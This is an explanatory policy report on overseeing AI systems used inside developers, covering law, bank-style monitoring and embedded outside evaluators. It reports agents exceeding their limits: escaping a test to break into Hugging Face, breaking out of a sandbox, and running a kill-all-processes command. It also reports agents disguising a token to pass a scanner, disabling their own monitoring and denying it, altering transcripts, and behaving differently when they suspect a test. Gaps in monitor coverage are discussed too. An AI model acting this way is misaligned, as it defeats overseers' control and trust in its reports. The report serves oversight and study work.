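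The main dispute is whether the Act covers an agent that escapes during a test. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the interview, also quotes him calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service. An unnamed Commission official partly agreed, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

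Scannell's reading fits the wording better. Putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, and nobody at OpenAI intended an attack on Hugging Face. The official's reading makes the Act's application depend on a system's effects, which is sensible policy but not obviously what the text provides. It would also leave a large gap, because a dangerous test that stayed inside the company would remain exempt, and regulators would gain authority only after containment had failed.

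The Commission may not need to decide whether the Act covers a prototype if it can show that the companies mishandled the risks of models already on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell general-purpose models in the EU, so both already have duties under the Act. One of the models in the OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not the internal prototype. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This narrower argument would help the Commission win the case but leave the legal position of purely internal models uncertain.

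### Lawsuits that do not depend on release

American authorities and campaigners have mostly relied on general laws. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Bot Mutiny describes a separate suit by a legal non-profit, which claims that the agents' break-in violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls that suit completely without merit. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating possible harm to consumers and has demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

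Hacking laws apply even if the software that did the hacking was never sold, which is an advantage over the AI Act. But they are hard to use against OpenAI because they generally punish people who *knowingly* enter a system without permission, and the company's monitoring had failed to flag what its agents were doing. A negligence claim may fit the facts better, since it concerns the precautions the company should have taken.

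Like any lawsuit, these cases depend on somebody noticing a harm and tracing it to its source. Hugging Face could do that, but a borrower whom an internal model described unfairly probably could not.

### The case against wider coverage

Extending these laws would cost money, and continuous oversight would cost more than occasional reports. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer produces 20 internal versions of a model a month and each takes one person three weeks to assess. That is 60 weeks of work a month, or about 14 full-time staff. A company with thousands of employees could easily afford this, but 14 people might be half the workforce of a small laboratory. It therefore makes sense to limit such duties to the largest developers, as California and New York do.

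Kwon and Casper reply that oversight of internal models can largely reuse the safety work developers already do for their public ones. This argument is persuasive for an internal model that closely resembles a product the company sells, but less so for an experimental model that changes daily and that the company may discard within a week.

Trade secrets are a more serious objection. Regulators would need to know what a company's unreleased models can do and how it uses them, and its competitors would like to know the same things. The information could leak through a security breach or a public-records request. Anthropic's cuts to METR's report suggest that developers take this risk seriously. Kwon and Casper note that regulators in other high-risk industries have found ways to inspect confidential material without publishing it. Such inspections require secure facilities and expert staff,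 and the public has to rely on the regulator's judgment, as it does with bank examinations.

The objection about research is strongest for safety research. Scientists who study deception may need to train a deceptive model, and others need models without the usual refusals to find out what an attacker could do. They would probably run fewer experiments if each one required a full risk assessment. A narrow exemption of the kind Pistillo describes would protect much of this work, provided that researchers keep it small and contained. But OpenAI's test also had a legitimate safety purpose, and its containment failed, so a research purpose alone should not be enough to qualify for the exemption.

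How well a law balances these concerns depends largely on where it sets the threshold. Kwon and Casper consider basing duties on what a system does, such as whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure or performs work the company relies on. This targets the risk well, but a regulator would usually have to trust the company's own account of what the system does. Kwon and Casper also consider a limit on the total computing power a company may use to run a model internally before it must comply. That would be easier to verify and harder to evade, but it could cover the wrong systems. An assistant that summarises meetings for a whole company might exceed the limit in a week, while an agent that changes a few lines of security code might never reach it.

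## How can a company monitor AI at work inside it?

Regulators mostly depend on a company's own account of what its internal AI does, and that account can be accurate only if the company has monitored the AI. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, published an introduction to the subject in December 2026. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to detect mistakes and unauthorised actions or strategies, so that automatic safeguards or people can step in. It also warns that many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

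A hypothetical bank uses an AI agent to reconcile its accounts. Each morning the agent compares the bank's ledger with statements from other banks and investigates entries that don't match. If the bank owes someone money, the agent drafts a payment, and an employee in the operations department releases it.

### Finding every system

The bank's inventory lists this agent because somebody had to approve buying it, so tools that arrived without approval won't be on it. An analyst with a backlog of unmatched entries may paste them into a chatbot on a personal account, which sends client data to a company the bank has no contract with. Another may write a script that calls a language model and leave it running under their own login. The ledger's vendor may switch on AI-suggested matches in a routine update, so a system nobody at the bank chose influences which entries the agent has to investigate.

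These tools leave different traces. Network records show visits to chatbot websites, expense claims show subscriptions, and a list of active access keys shows which scripts can call a model. Vendor features are harder to spot because the data goes to a supplier the bank already uses. The bank has to read the release notes and check the settings after each update, unless the contract makes the vendor ask before adding such features. None of these checks will detect an employee using a chatbot on their own phone, so the bank also has to ask its staff.

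Even a company that builds its own AI tools can fail to monitor some of their use inside the company. OpenAI said earlier in 2026 that its monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and that the rest came mainly from custom or local setups.

### Rating by reach, not by audience

According to UK AISI's primer, an agent's potential harm grows with its access and with the stakes of its work, and financial services are a high-stakes setting. Access and stakes are a better basis for rating the bank's systems than who sees them. Rating by who sees them would put the reconciliation agent near the bottom, since no customer deals with it.

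The worst-case loss from this agent is roughly the largest payment it can draft, times the number of drafts a day, times the number of days before anyone would notice. If the agent can draft 40 payments a day of up to £50,000 each, and someone would notice after one day, that comes to £2 million. If nobody would notice for 20 working days, it is £40 million. The real loss would almost certainly be smaller, because an employee would have to release every bad payment, but the company shouldn't assume that its controls work when it rates the agent. By the same measure, a chatbot that answers questions about the expenses policy rates low even if all 10,000 employees use it.

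An agent that works over several days poses a particular problem here because banks reconcile accounts partly to catch wrong payments. If the agent drafts a wrong payment on Monday and reconciles the same account on Tuesday, it may accept its own mistake and report that everything balances. A different system or a person should therefore reconcile any account the agent has drafted payments from. Banks have long separated these duties among human clerks for the same reason.

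### Limiting what the agent can do

The agent should have its own login that can read the ledger but not change it. It should be able to draft payments only to payees already on a list, and it should not be able to release those payments. A cap of £200,000 a day on its drafts would cut the one-day worst case by 90%.

The payment system has to enforce these limits, because an agent may work around an instruction or a filter. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when staff began using a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one task, a scanner detected an access token, a kind of password for software, and blocked the model. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together when the program ran. In another, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging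 tool, but the rules of the benchmark it was working on asked for a post on the public site GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted to GitHub.

An agent can get a password past a filter by disguising it, but it has far fewer ways to release money if its account lacks permission to do so.

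The bank also needs to keep the agent away from the monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it. The bank should keep the monitor's settings and the logs under accounts that the agent cannot use.

### What to record

For each session, the bank should log the agent's instructions, the model version, the records it opened, every command it ran, every draft and the name of the employee who released it. From a log of payments alone, the bank could tell that money went to the wrong payee, but not whether the agent misread a statement, obeyed an instruction hidden in an invoice or relied on a bad match from the ledger's new feature. The logs should go straight to storage that the agent can't edit, because OpenAI's agents altered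 transcripts of their own reasoning during the Hugging Face episode.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* identifies four kinds of evidence about what a model is doing: its internal activations (the numbers it computes as it works), its chain of thought (the text it writes while reasoning), its actions, and its messages to other agents. A bank that rents its model can usually see the actions and messages, and perhaps some of the chain of thought, but not the activations.

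The experts UK AISI interviewed for that report disagreed about whether monitoring actions, with some power to block or reverse them, is enough to prevent harm. It may well be enough for our agent's payments, because each one is a visible action that the bank can hold. It is less likely to be enough for reconciling, where the agent might give a plausible but false explanation for a missing £30,000. A reviewer who sees only that the agent closed the item would have no reason to object.

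### Reading the logs

Simple software can do much of the first pass. It can flag a payee who isn't on the list, an invoice that the agent has paid before, or an amount just under a limit. A language model can then read the whole session and look for behaviour that no rule describes.

The monitor needs to cover the whole session because each step may look harmless on its own. OpenAI drew this conclusion from the token episode and built a monitor that follows a model's work from start to finish. At the bank, one draft of £9,900 to a supplier may be unremarkable, but five in a morning stand out when each is just below the amount that needs a second signature.

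People should read the alarms and also a random sample of the sessions that raised none, to learn what the software misses. Random samples help catch common faults but are nearly useless for rare ones. As a rule of thumb, if reviewers read n sessions at random and find no faults, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. If the agent runs 2,000 sessions a month and reviewers find nothing wrong in 300 of them, the rate is probably below 1%, which still allows up to 20 bad sessions a month. To show that faults affect fewer than one session in 10,000, they would have to read 30,000 sessions without finding a fault, which is 15 months of the agent's work.

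### When to look again, and who can stop it

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company records its justification for accepting a model's remaining risk, together with the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". A bank could do the same for the reconciliation agent, writing down that its approval assumes the current model version, a person who releases every payment, the existing payee list and about 40 drafts a day. A change to any of these would trigger a new review. Gradual growth should count too, so the bank should compare the agent with the version it last reviewed, not with last week's.

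The bank also has to decide who can stop the agent. Somebody on every shift should be able to do it without a manager's permission, by cancelling its login rather than asking it to stop. Somebody also has to know how to reconcile the accounts by hand, because otherwise stopping the agent stops the work, and the person on shift will hesitate.

How quickly a company must respond to a warning depends on what the agent can do without human approval. If a bank's agent drafts 40 payments a day for a person to release, responding within an hour is probably fast enough. If the bank later let the agent release ten payments a minute, 600 payments would go out in an hour, and only software could react in time. OpenAI's monitor for long-running models can automatically pause a session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false.

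Restarting is easier to get wrong, because by then people want the tool back. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk tests after AI agents in one of its hacking tests acted against real people. In its incident report, AISI committed to three changes before resuming those tests: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a reassessment of how it designs the tests. It announced on 1 October that it had made the changes and could resume most of its testing. Because AISI had set these conditions in advance, it had less room to restart with only the fixes it had managed to make.

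### What AI developers report about their own monitoring

In the first of several accounts of its internal monitoring in 2026, OpenAI described using GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its strongest models at the time, to read everything its coding agents saw and did, including their reasoning. The system sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. IT Brief Australia reports that in the first five months, none of the tens of millions of sessions reached the highest level of severity, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions raised moderate alarms, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. In some of the real cases, agents had disguised commands to get past monitors or tried to upload files to the public internet.

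If "tens of millions" means 20 million, the monitor raised a moderate alarm in about one session in 20,000, which a small team could handle. It is harder to tell how much the monitor missed. OpenAI's evidence is that it flagged every case employees had separately reported, and others they had not. This check is useful, but employees report only what they notice, so it provides little evidence about whether the monitor would catch a fault that an agent has taken care to hide.

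The monitor also has to receive the agents' traffic. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that outside evaluators estimated that 99.2% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents, Codex, was eligible for monitoring, but only 75% to 94% of all agent traffic from its strongest models was. A company can therefore truthfully report near-complete coverage of one kind of agent while up to a quarter of the agent traffic from its strongest models goes unmonitored.

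The long-running model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured, and the company paused internal access. It then built the new monitor and replayed a small set of the earlier situations to see whether the new safeguards would catch the failures. They caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The company restored limited access and reported in July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

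The replay was a fairly easy test because OpenAI had used those same failures to design the safeguards. OpenAI's severity ratings are also open to question. In one of the "low-severity" misses, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine it was using. The command timed out before it took effect. OpenAI may be right that little would have been lost, but a rating should reflect what the command could have done as well as what it did.

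OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers its monitoring system had by October: probes that read a model's activations, a model that reviews sessions, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response. The order suggests that checks that need few resources cover a great deal of traffic, while those that need more cover only what looks suspicious. OpenAI tests the layers on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits samples of current traffic. Monitoring still takes considerable extra computing power, which eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts at 20% during development.

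According to Anthropic's October disclosure about Claude's actions on real websites, it took two months to detect and report the false tip to Philadelphia's police. That delay isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 30 minutes, because OpenAI measured how long an alarm takes to reach a person, while the two months started with the event itself. For somebody harmed by an internal system, only the time since the event matters, and a company can have an excellent record of responding to alarms even if its monitor never flags the event that harmed them.

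Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework mostly sets out commitments rather than results. The September 2025 version extended the company's safety reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. The company had earlier proposed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a first safeguard against deception, for as long as the model needs to reason in text for complicated tasks.

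monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, observe that AI monitors are now the main oversight of developers' internal agents and that developers often build them from their own internal models. They would have a developer show that its monitors cover every internal use, that they can detect an agent that has gone rogue, and that the monitors themselves deserve trust. The last point matters because a monitor built from the same model as the agent may share its blind spots, or conceivably cover for it. An OpenAI researcher has said that the company checks each session with several monitors, including older models. A bank has an easier remedy and can rent its monitor from a different supplier.

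### Why most alarms are false

Serious faults are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a month, of which 100 contain a serious fault. The monitor catches 90% of the faulty sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It raises 90 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones (0.5% of 999,900), so fewer than 2 in 100 alarms are real.

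In general, if a share p of sessions is faulty, the monitor catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

When p is very small, this is roughly pc/f, so it depends on how the false alarm rate compares with the rate of real faults. Here the monitor flags 50 good sessions in every 10,000, while only one session in 10,000 is bad.

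Each alarm takes perhaps 15 minutes to check, so 5,090 alarms take about 1,270 hours. At 130 working hours a month, that is full-time work for about ten people, who spend less than 23 of those hours on real faults. The table shows the effect of different improvements. In the last row, a second check covers only the sessions the monitor has flagged and passes on 90% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones.

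| Invented figures, per million sessions | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Faults missed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 10 | 1,270 |
| Catches 99% of faults | 99 | 5,000 | 1.9% | 1 | 1,270 |
| Wrongly flags only 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% | 10 | 150 |
| Original monitor plus a second check | 81 | 500 | 14% | 19 | 145 |

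Cutting false alarms to a tenth reduces the workload from ten people to just over one, while catching more faults barely changes it. This is a strong argument for layers like OpenAI's. But the second check also screens out nine real faults, and the figures hold only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the monitor. If both are versions of one model, the second check may well repeat the monitor's false alarms, and the workload would then fall by less.

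Responding quickly to alarms also takes staff, even if there are few alarms. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time jobs before allowing for holidays. Most companies won't pay for that to monitor AI office assistants, but they might for agents that can move money.

A company that can't check every alarm at once has to rank them, and the ranking should account for the possible loss as well as the chance that each alarm is real. Suppose one alarm has a 10% chance of being real and involves £2,000, while another has a 1% chance and involves £500,000. The expected losses are £200 and £5,000, so reviewers should start with the second. They should also give priority to anything they can still stop, such as a payment that leaves at noon. If a good ranking puts 80 of the 90 real faults among the top 1,000 alarms, a team of two can find most of the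 faults by reading those alarms, and 8% of the alarms they read will be real. They should still read a few alarms from the bottom of the list every week, because otherwise they wouldn't find out if the ranking was wrong.

Our bank's single agent runs 2,000 sessions a month. The same monitor would raise about ten false alarms each month, which one person can check in an afternoon. But at the same fault rate, a real alarm would come only once every five or six months, after about 55 false ones.

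### Approval by habit

A reviewer in that position learns to treat alarms as meaningless, because dismissing every one unread would be right about 98% of the time. An employee who releases the agent's drafts has even less reason to check. If 999 drafts in 1,000 are correct, approving them all unread is right 99.9% of the time and much faster than reading them.

Both habits played a part in Citigroup's mistaken order. The trader approved it despite the warnings, and the desk on monitoring duty did not report it. We can't tell from one incident how often people do this, but it shows that trained staff with a great deal of money at stake can fail at both tasks on the same day.

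The bank can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. It could insert ten wrong drafts a month among the agent's real ones, block them from being paid, and count how many the staff catch. If they catch four, the bank knows that its final check stops fewer than half the bad payments that reach it, and should rely more on caps and payee lists. Planted errors also help with boredom, because reviewers who know that some drafts are wrong have a reason to read them. OpenAI's staff test the monitoring software in a similar way, by setting off its alarms on purpose.

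It also helps to make the approver type the amount from the original invoice and to release the payment only if it matches the draft, because they then can't approve it without opening the invoice. This takes perhaps half a minute per payment, so the bank would probably reserve it for large ones. Checking 40 drafts a day this way would take 20 minutes, which seems worth it, but checking 4,000 from a busier agent would take more than 33 hours.

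### Useful tools that nobody reports

Staff often know about a problem before any monitor detects it, and about an unapproved tool long before the compliance department does, but they have reasons to keep quiet. An analyst who uses an unapproved chatbot to clear a backlog quickly would lose the chatbot by reporting it, and might be disciplined. A team that has met its targets with the help of a reconciliation agent has little to gain from reporting that the agent sometimes invents explanations.

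There is little direct evidence on whether employees are reluctant to report problems with AI. OpenAI's monitor found cases that no employee had reported, but employees may have failed to notice them rather than chosen to keep quiet. The AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma cases offer clearer evidence of motive, but the people accused of hiding faults had far more at stake than an analyst using a chatbot, so these cases can't show how often ordinary staff keep quiet.

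Monitoring can make employees more reluctant to disclose their use of AI. If a monitor keeps interrupting honest work, people have a reason to move that work somewhere unmonitored. OpenAI says its first safeguards for the long-running model were deliberately conservative, and it has been tuning them to interrupt less. It also restored staff access to the model after a pause, with closer monitoring. Employees at a bank who expect their unapproved tools to be banned may not report them in a survey, so the bank could let anyone who declares a tool within a month keep it or get an approved equivalent, unless the tool turns out to be dangerous.

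### Models that suspect a test

The bank will presumably test its agent on made-up accounts before letting it near real ones. The results are a good guide only if the agent behaves the same way with both. In its May 2026 report on oversight, UK AISI found that the strongest models are getting better at spotting tests and may act differently when they do. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, argues that monitoring agents in use is becoming more important because developers can't yet guarantee that the agents will behave as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

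A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less if the model then does what it would have done anyway. Anthropic has tried to measure how often the suspicion changes what its models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the company looked inside its models during automated audits and found that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit will be too optimistic, but the 43% could include changes in either direction.

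A small experiment suggests that an AI agent can behave much better when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into taking a forbidden shortcut, and the model took it in 34% of attempts. When peralice added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the figure only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it concerns one unusual task. But if a bank's test resembled the version with the extra line and the agent's real work resembled the version without it, the agent would misbehave almost five times as often at work as in the test.

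A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examined the AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people by tampering with software. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. An agent that wrongly decided a bank's ledger was part of a test might be careless with real money, and a monitor reading its reasoning would find an innocent explanation.

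Developers are relying less on tests alone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring of training and internal use, simulated deployments, and audits by people trying to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* likewise pairs tests with close monitoring once staff start using a model.

The bank has a simpler option because it already employs people who reconcile accounts. For a month, the agent could work on the real ledger while staff do the same job by hand, and the bank could compare the results and discard the agent's drafts. The agent would have few signs that this was a trial, since its data and tools would be the ones it uses later. The trial requires a month of double work and can rule out only fairly common faults. By the 3/n rule, if 2,000 sessions produced no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 670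 sessions, or three a month.

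## Who outside the company should be able to look inside?

A company that monitors its internal AI well collects logs, alarms and test results that only its own staff can read, and it decides which of them to describe to outsiders. Some companies describe more than they have to. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses the report that Anthropic published in August 2026. In that report, Anthropic admitted to an instance in which agents ran unrestricted and unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, but readers still have to presume that it left out nothing worse.

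Even a candid company can overlook its own faults, and preparing files for an outsider can reveal them. Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found the three break-ins by Claude that it disclosed in July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's staff found those transcripts in August because they were assembling files to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

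### What each remedy reveals

| Remedy | What outsiders learn | Who learns it | How soon after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public report | What the company chooses to publish | Everyone | At the next report, if the company knows of the fault |
| Confidential summary | The company's own conclusions | A regulator | Up to three months after the company's assessment, under California's and New York's laws |
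| Incident report | The facts of one event | A regulator, sometimes the public | Within days of discovery, which may itself come late |
| Protection for staff who speak up | What an employee has seen | A regulator, the board or the press | When the employee decides to speak |
| Periodic audit | Whether a sample of systems and records meets a standard | The company, and often a regulator | At the next audit that catches it |
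| Inspectors on the premises | How systems and staff work from day to day | The inspectors, and others if they publish or escalate | Possibly within days |

Public reports, summaries and incident reports can include only what the company knows and is willing to write down. Protecting staff who report problems helps when managers are hiding something that employees know. Several people at AXA Rosenberg knew about the coding error nine months before the SEC did. The SEC has since begun paying informants 10–30% of what it collects in larger cases, which would give someone in that position a reason to report the error. But no employee could have reported Wells Fargo's faulty fee calculation until someone noticed it.

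Auditors and inspectors can find faults that the company has missed, and they find them sooner if they check more often. If they check every T months and have a chance q of spotting a given fault each time, they take T × (1/q − ½) months on average to find it. An annual audit with a 50% chance takes 18 months. A weekly inspection takes nine and a half weeks, even with only a 10% chance each time. These figures assume that each check has an independent chance of finding the fault, which is too optimistic if the inspector keeps repeating the same test.

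Illinois requires annual audits of its large AI developers, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Large American banks have had a more intensive arrangement for decades.

### Examiners who work inside the bank

The OCC has long kept a permanent team at each of the biggest national banks, led by an examiner-in-charge. Federal law lets its examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question staff under oath. Resident examiners read the bank's risk reports, internal audits and board papers. They meet managers regularly and examine particular subjects in depth, such as mortgage servicing or a new credit model. When they find a serious weakness, they record it as a "matter requiring attention" and expect the bank to correct it. If the bank doesn't, the OCC can issue a public order or fine the bank.

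The successes are hard to count because nearly everything short of a public order or fine stays confidential, so economists have looked for the effect indirectly. Supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser of the New York Fed reported in 2020 that these banks had less risky loans than similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts, and did not grow more slowly or earn less. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche of the Federal Reserve Board studied a regulator of savings and loan associations that lost most of its supervisory staff when it moved an office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. They found that the lenders it supervised then took more risk. Both papers come from inside the Federal Reserve, and they examine the amount of supervision a bank gets, not whether the examiners sit in the building.

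The failures are better documented. In May 2012 The New York Times reported that about 110 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan, but none in the offices of the unit where the London Whale traded. A Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the OCC had not followed up when the unit repeatedly breached its risk limits or when the bank left some of the unit's figures out of its routine reports. At Wells Fargo, staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The OCC's own 2017 review found that in 2010 its examiners had discussed 700 internal complaints about sales practices with a senior executive, but it found no record that they had investigated the cause.

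Regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the interests of the firms they supervise, might explain why examiners who see a problem don't pursue it. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia, to find out what its supervisors had done wrong before the financial crisis. He reported that they deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. One person told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs for the New York Fed, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. She alleged that the Fed fired her in 2012 for refusing to change a critical finding about the bank's conflicts of interest. The Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds.

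This can happen without corruption, because examiners depend on the bank's managers for information every day and a tense relationship makes the job harder. Supervisors try to limit the problem by rotating examiners between banks, and US law bars certain senior examiners from taking paid work at a bank for a year after supervising it.

### Employee-like access at AI developers

AI developers have no resident examiners. Outside evaluators have mostly tested their models remotely, through the same kind of interface that customers use. Charnock and colleagues argue for embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. (Jacob Charnock also led the paper on what developers should disclose about internal deployments, with other co-authors.)

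In March 2026, a METR employee began a three-week attack on part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. One of the flaws they found was that changing a single setting made the software misclassify an agent's traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to read it. METR called this "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who could only send questions to the model would have had almost no chance of finding the flaw, because it was in the system around the model.

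Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an assessment into seven questions and recommend an answer to each.

| Question | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment |
| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
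| How long does it last? | Continuously |
| When do they investigate further? | After serious incidents or material changes |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed in advance |
| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Whom do they alert? | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

Monitoring, security and alignment were chosen because outsiders can already assess them to some extent, but only with employee-like access. For monitoring, evaluators would check whether the monitors cover the agent activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harmful behaviour and whether anybody reviews the alarms. For security, they would check what restrictions apply to the agents and whether an agent can get around them. For alignment, they would test for deception and similar behaviour from training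 onwards, and judge whether today's methods are likely to work on stronger models. Alignment looks by far the hardest to assess. An evaluator can plant a forbidden action and see whether the monitor catches it, but nobody has an equally direct test of a model's aims, and the strongest models often identify a situation as a possible test.

The developer could ask for cuts to the quarterly report only to protect sensitive information, and the evaluators would say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. Quarterly reports would give outsiders much more information than they get now, but they are slow for this industry. If staff get a new model one to four months before the public does, a report may describe a model that staff have already stopped using.

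The plan for escalating concerns is weaker than the one in banking. An OCC examiner works for the agency that can order a bank to change. An embedded evaluator could only report concerns, at first to the developer's own management or board. Charnock and colleagues want the most serious unresolved concerns to go to a government body, but only as the practice matures.

### Who has agreed, and who has started

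In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access on an ongoing basis. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. This is a looser promise, because an auditor can work without employee-like access.

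Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started, that the company was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and that it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the METR team has six people, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

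OpenAI's main experience with outside access, as of September, was the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for which METR and Redwood Research spent six days in OpenAI's offices. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the reading to unreliable AI tools. Formal access is therefore of little use without time and suitable tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar view of Anthropic's arrangement from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

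### What METR could tell from Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of 20 October shows what outsiders can do with documents alone. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) checked this claim for METR using only the internal version of the risk report. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. The review predates the new terms, so Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

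Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

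This is useful to a reader who can see only the public version, because the reviewers confirm the conclusion, give different reasons for it, and warn that the missing evidence is unfavourable. The reasons matter more than the conclusion. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much, its safety gives little assurance about the next model. But the reviewers could judge only what Anthropic had written. If they had reviewed a similar report in July, they could not have discovered the fourth break-in, because Anthropic didn't know about it.

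METR had much deeper access for its study of Anthropic's research pace. In the resulting *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The deeper access led to a more specific disagreement, but it left the public with less to check, because the terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information and it redacted heavily. METR did publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The redaction terms announced in October are narrower, though they still cover model architecture, and a broad reading of that category could hide a lot.

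Reviewers can also get a company to revise its own account. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to change the public version. Comparing companies is harder because each has to agree to take part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could include only developers that agreed.

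### Amodei's proposals and who would benefit

A company can end a voluntary arrangement at any time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) therefore outlines legislation for the most advanced developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in each company. It would also limit developers' use of AI to build better AI and let the government block risky training.

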